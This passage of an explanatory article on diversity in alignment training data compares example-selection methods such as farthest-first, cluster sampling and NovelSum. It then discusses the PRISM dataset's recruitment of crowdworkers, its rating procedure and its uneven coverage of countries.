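| Farthest first | 1.31 | 1.45 |

Choosing examples at random came last on Qwen but beat one of the other methods on Llama. The differences on Llama were small. On one test, random choice scored 6.18 out of 10 and cluster sampling scored 6.33. Selecting examples by NovelSum gave the best Llama result, at 1.55.

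Farthest-first selection tends to pick outliers, and gibberish is usually an outlier. Yang and colleagues removed short and anomalous examples before selection, partly because these tended to be low in quality and far from everything else. Filtering out anomalies is riskier with value data, because it could remove an uncommon moral view along with the nonsense.

Selection can't add values that are missing from the pool, so Jung and colleagues combine it with further generation. Their method groups the existing examples by their effect on a small model's weights, generates new ones, and keeps only those that fall into sparsely filled groups. On mathematics problems, this kept improving the trained model beyond 100,000 examples, by which point ordinary generation had stopped helping. However, moral views are harder to check than mathematics problems. A sparse group of value statements may express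 a real view that the generator rarely produces, or a view that hardly anybody holds. If a developer fills every sparse group to the same level, the dataset will overstate how much people disagree.

### Recruiting a wider range of people

The most direct way to add missing perspectives is to ask more kinds of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) draws on 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their values and, in two to five sentences, how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with AI models.

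*PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised training, describes the procedure. In the opening turn, participants wrote any prompt they liked and rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants couldn't see the underlying scores of 1 to 100, so that they wouldn't fixate on a number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at each later turn. Every rating is linked to the participant's anonymous profile.

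Coverage of the 75 countries is less even than the number suggests. The British and American census samples have 300 people each. Even if the other 900 participants were spread equally over the remaining 73 countries, the effective number of countries would be about 34. In fact, they were spread less evenly. Agarwal and colleagues counted nine participants from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe.

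People who speak for themselves are less likely to be caricatures than characters written by a model, but one person can't represent a country. If a dataset included only one Brazilian and a developer gave each country equal weight, that person's opinions would count as Brazil's. Recruiting only English speakers and online workers also leaves out many of the people whose values are hardest to find in existing data.

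Wider recruitment increases diversity most when participants can express views that are missing from the models' answers. PRISM allows this by having participants describe their values in writing, but its ratings only compare answers the models gave.
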